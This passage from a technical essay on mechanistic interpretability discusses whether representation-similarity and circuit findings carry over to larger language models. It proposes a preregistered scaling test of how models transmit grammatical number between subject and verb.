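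Comparing the vectors directly avoids dictionaries, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with the number of entries per vector, even when the vectors are unrelated. With $d$ entries per vector and $n$ inputs, the spurious part of the score grows roughly as $d/n$. Deeper models also get higher scores if researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger et al. shuffled which vectors belong to which inputs, repeated the whole analysis many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced.

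When they applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models place the same inputs close together, the correlation stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between which inputs are related and how far apart they are, rather than between local and overall similarity. In its analysis, models increasingly agree on which inputs are related, both nearby and across the whole set, but much less on the distances between them. None of this concerns grammar specifically, but any claim that larger models encode grammar more similarly needs the same correction.

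Training text also matters. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared separately trained models of nine languages. Models of different languages became steadily more similar as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. But two models of the same language trained on different amounts of text were more alike than models of different languages.

### The same behaviour by different means

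One reason to doubt that a finding will carry over is that training rewards correct predictions regardless of how the model makes them. A larger model can do the same task in more ways, so it may do it differently from the small model.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three models from one family that recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. For each model, it looks for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from a prompt about another country, would switch the answer more than 90 percent of the time. That set had two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion.

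A difference in the number of heads can exaggerate the difference between mechanisms, because the count depends on the threshold for success. If two heads succeed 91 percent of the time in one model and 89 percent in another, a 90 percent threshold will give different counts even though the mechanisms barely differ. With a 95 percent threshold, He and colleagues found that even GPT-2 models that differed only in seed needed either two or three heads. A continuous measure of a mechanism's effect is therefore a better basis for comparison than the number of heads.

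Models can also share an algorithm but differ in how many heads carry out a step. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one algorithm for learning labels from examples in Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. One of its steps depends on two identifiable heads in Qwen but on many heads in the other two models. The paper has a useful rule for deciding whether a step replicates. The same intervention must have an effect in the same direction, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and a matched control must have no clear effect.

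Larger models might handle grammatical number the same way small ones do, or they might use different means. In either case, a larger model should prefer "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and a probe should find the subject's number inside it, so minimal pairs and probes can't show which is right. If models converge, the same intervention on grammatical number should work about equally well at every size and with every training mixture. If larger models use different means, perhaps relying more on memorised phrases or planning more of the sentence, the intervention's effect should shrink with size even though they still choose the right verb. Both could be partly right if models share the last step but reach it in different ways.

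### A test for number agreement

A suitable test could use causal language models of about 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, with the same design and amount of training text. Researchers would train each size on two mixtures, such as web text alone and web text with code, using five seeds for each. They would then use these 40 models to predict the result for a 10-billion-parameter model trained on each mixture.

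In Gemma 2B, one attention head carries the subject's number to the verb's position along a single direction. The question is whether attention also uses a single direction in another model. In "The farmer that the woman sees" and "The farmers that the woman sees", only attention can bring the subject's number to the last word. So if researchers replaced every attention output at "sees" in the singular phrase with the matching output from the plural phrase, the model would choose verbs exactly as it does after the plural phrase.

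They would instead swap only one direction in each layer's attention output, namely the difference between its averages for plural and singular subjects. Let $\Delta$ be the average log ratio of the probabilities of plural and singular verbs. The measure is

$$C = \frac{\Delta_{\text{swap}} - \Delta_{\text{singular}}}{\Delta_{\text{plural}} - \Delta_{\text{singular}}} - \tau$$

The fraction is like Solinsky and Pakhomov's measure of a feature's strength, with 1 meaning that the swap has as much effect as changing the subject. The correction $\tau$ is the value that the same procedure exceeds only 5 percent of the time when the singular and plural labels are shuffled. Longer vectors also make a direction harder to estimate, so the number of sentences should grow with vector length. Four sentences per entry would mean 2,048 sentences for vectors with 512 entries and 20,480 for vectors with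 5,120.

Researchers also have to choose the sentences in advance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one variant of a task worked on other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Researchers could estimate the directions from phrases like "The keys on the cabinet" and test them on relative clauses like the one about the farmer. A mechanism specific to one construction would fail this test. The test set should be large, because He and colleagues found that when a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts led to accepting it 38 percent of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 16 percent of the time.

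The prediction comes from a line fitted to the 40 smaller models:

$$C = a_{\text{mixture}} + b\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Suppose $C$ averages 0.80 with no slope, and models differing only in seed have a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95 percent prediction interval for a single 10-billion-parameter model is then about 0.69 to 0.91. With only one model at each of the four sizes and a single mixture, the interval would be 0.46 to 1.14, so almost any result would fall inside it.

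Researchers would publish the interval before examining the largest models. The table shows how they could interpret the results.

| Result at 10 billion parameters | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| About 0.8 with both mixtures | The finding carries over |
| About 0.4 with both mixtures, with accurate agreement | The larger models rely mostly on something else |
| About 0.8 with one mixture and 0.4 with the other | Whether it carries over depends on the training text |
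| The models often choose the wrong verb | The test can't be interpreted |

A correct prediction isn't always evidence that the mechanism carries over. If $C$ fell steadily in the smaller models and reached the predicted 0.3 in the largest, the trend would have continued but the mechanism would have lost most of its importance. Even a result of 0.8 would establish a match only on the functional axis. Different heads could carry the subject's grammatical number at each size, and the models could differ in how they identify the subject.

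Researchers in this field can already write down predictions before testing them. He et al. registered claims about circuits in seven models, along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 percent of them. However, they had already searched each model for promising attention heads, so predicting a result for an unexamined larger model would be a harder test.

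### What existing models allow

Researchers could run parts of the test now. DataDecide varies the training corpus, size and seed up to 1 billion parameters, so they could fit the line to its smaller models and predict the result for the largest. Pythia reaches 12 billion parameters but has only one main training corpus, and its repeated runs stop at 410 million. Paired suites such as Ettin would allow a similar comparison of training objectives if the measure were adapted to masked models.

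Researchers still lack a set of models above 1 billion parameters that varies both data mixture and seed. Training all 42 models in the proposed test on 300 billion tokens each would take about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a modest amount by current standards and roughly a sixth of the compute for Llama 3.1 8B. The 40 smaller models would use about two-thirds of that.
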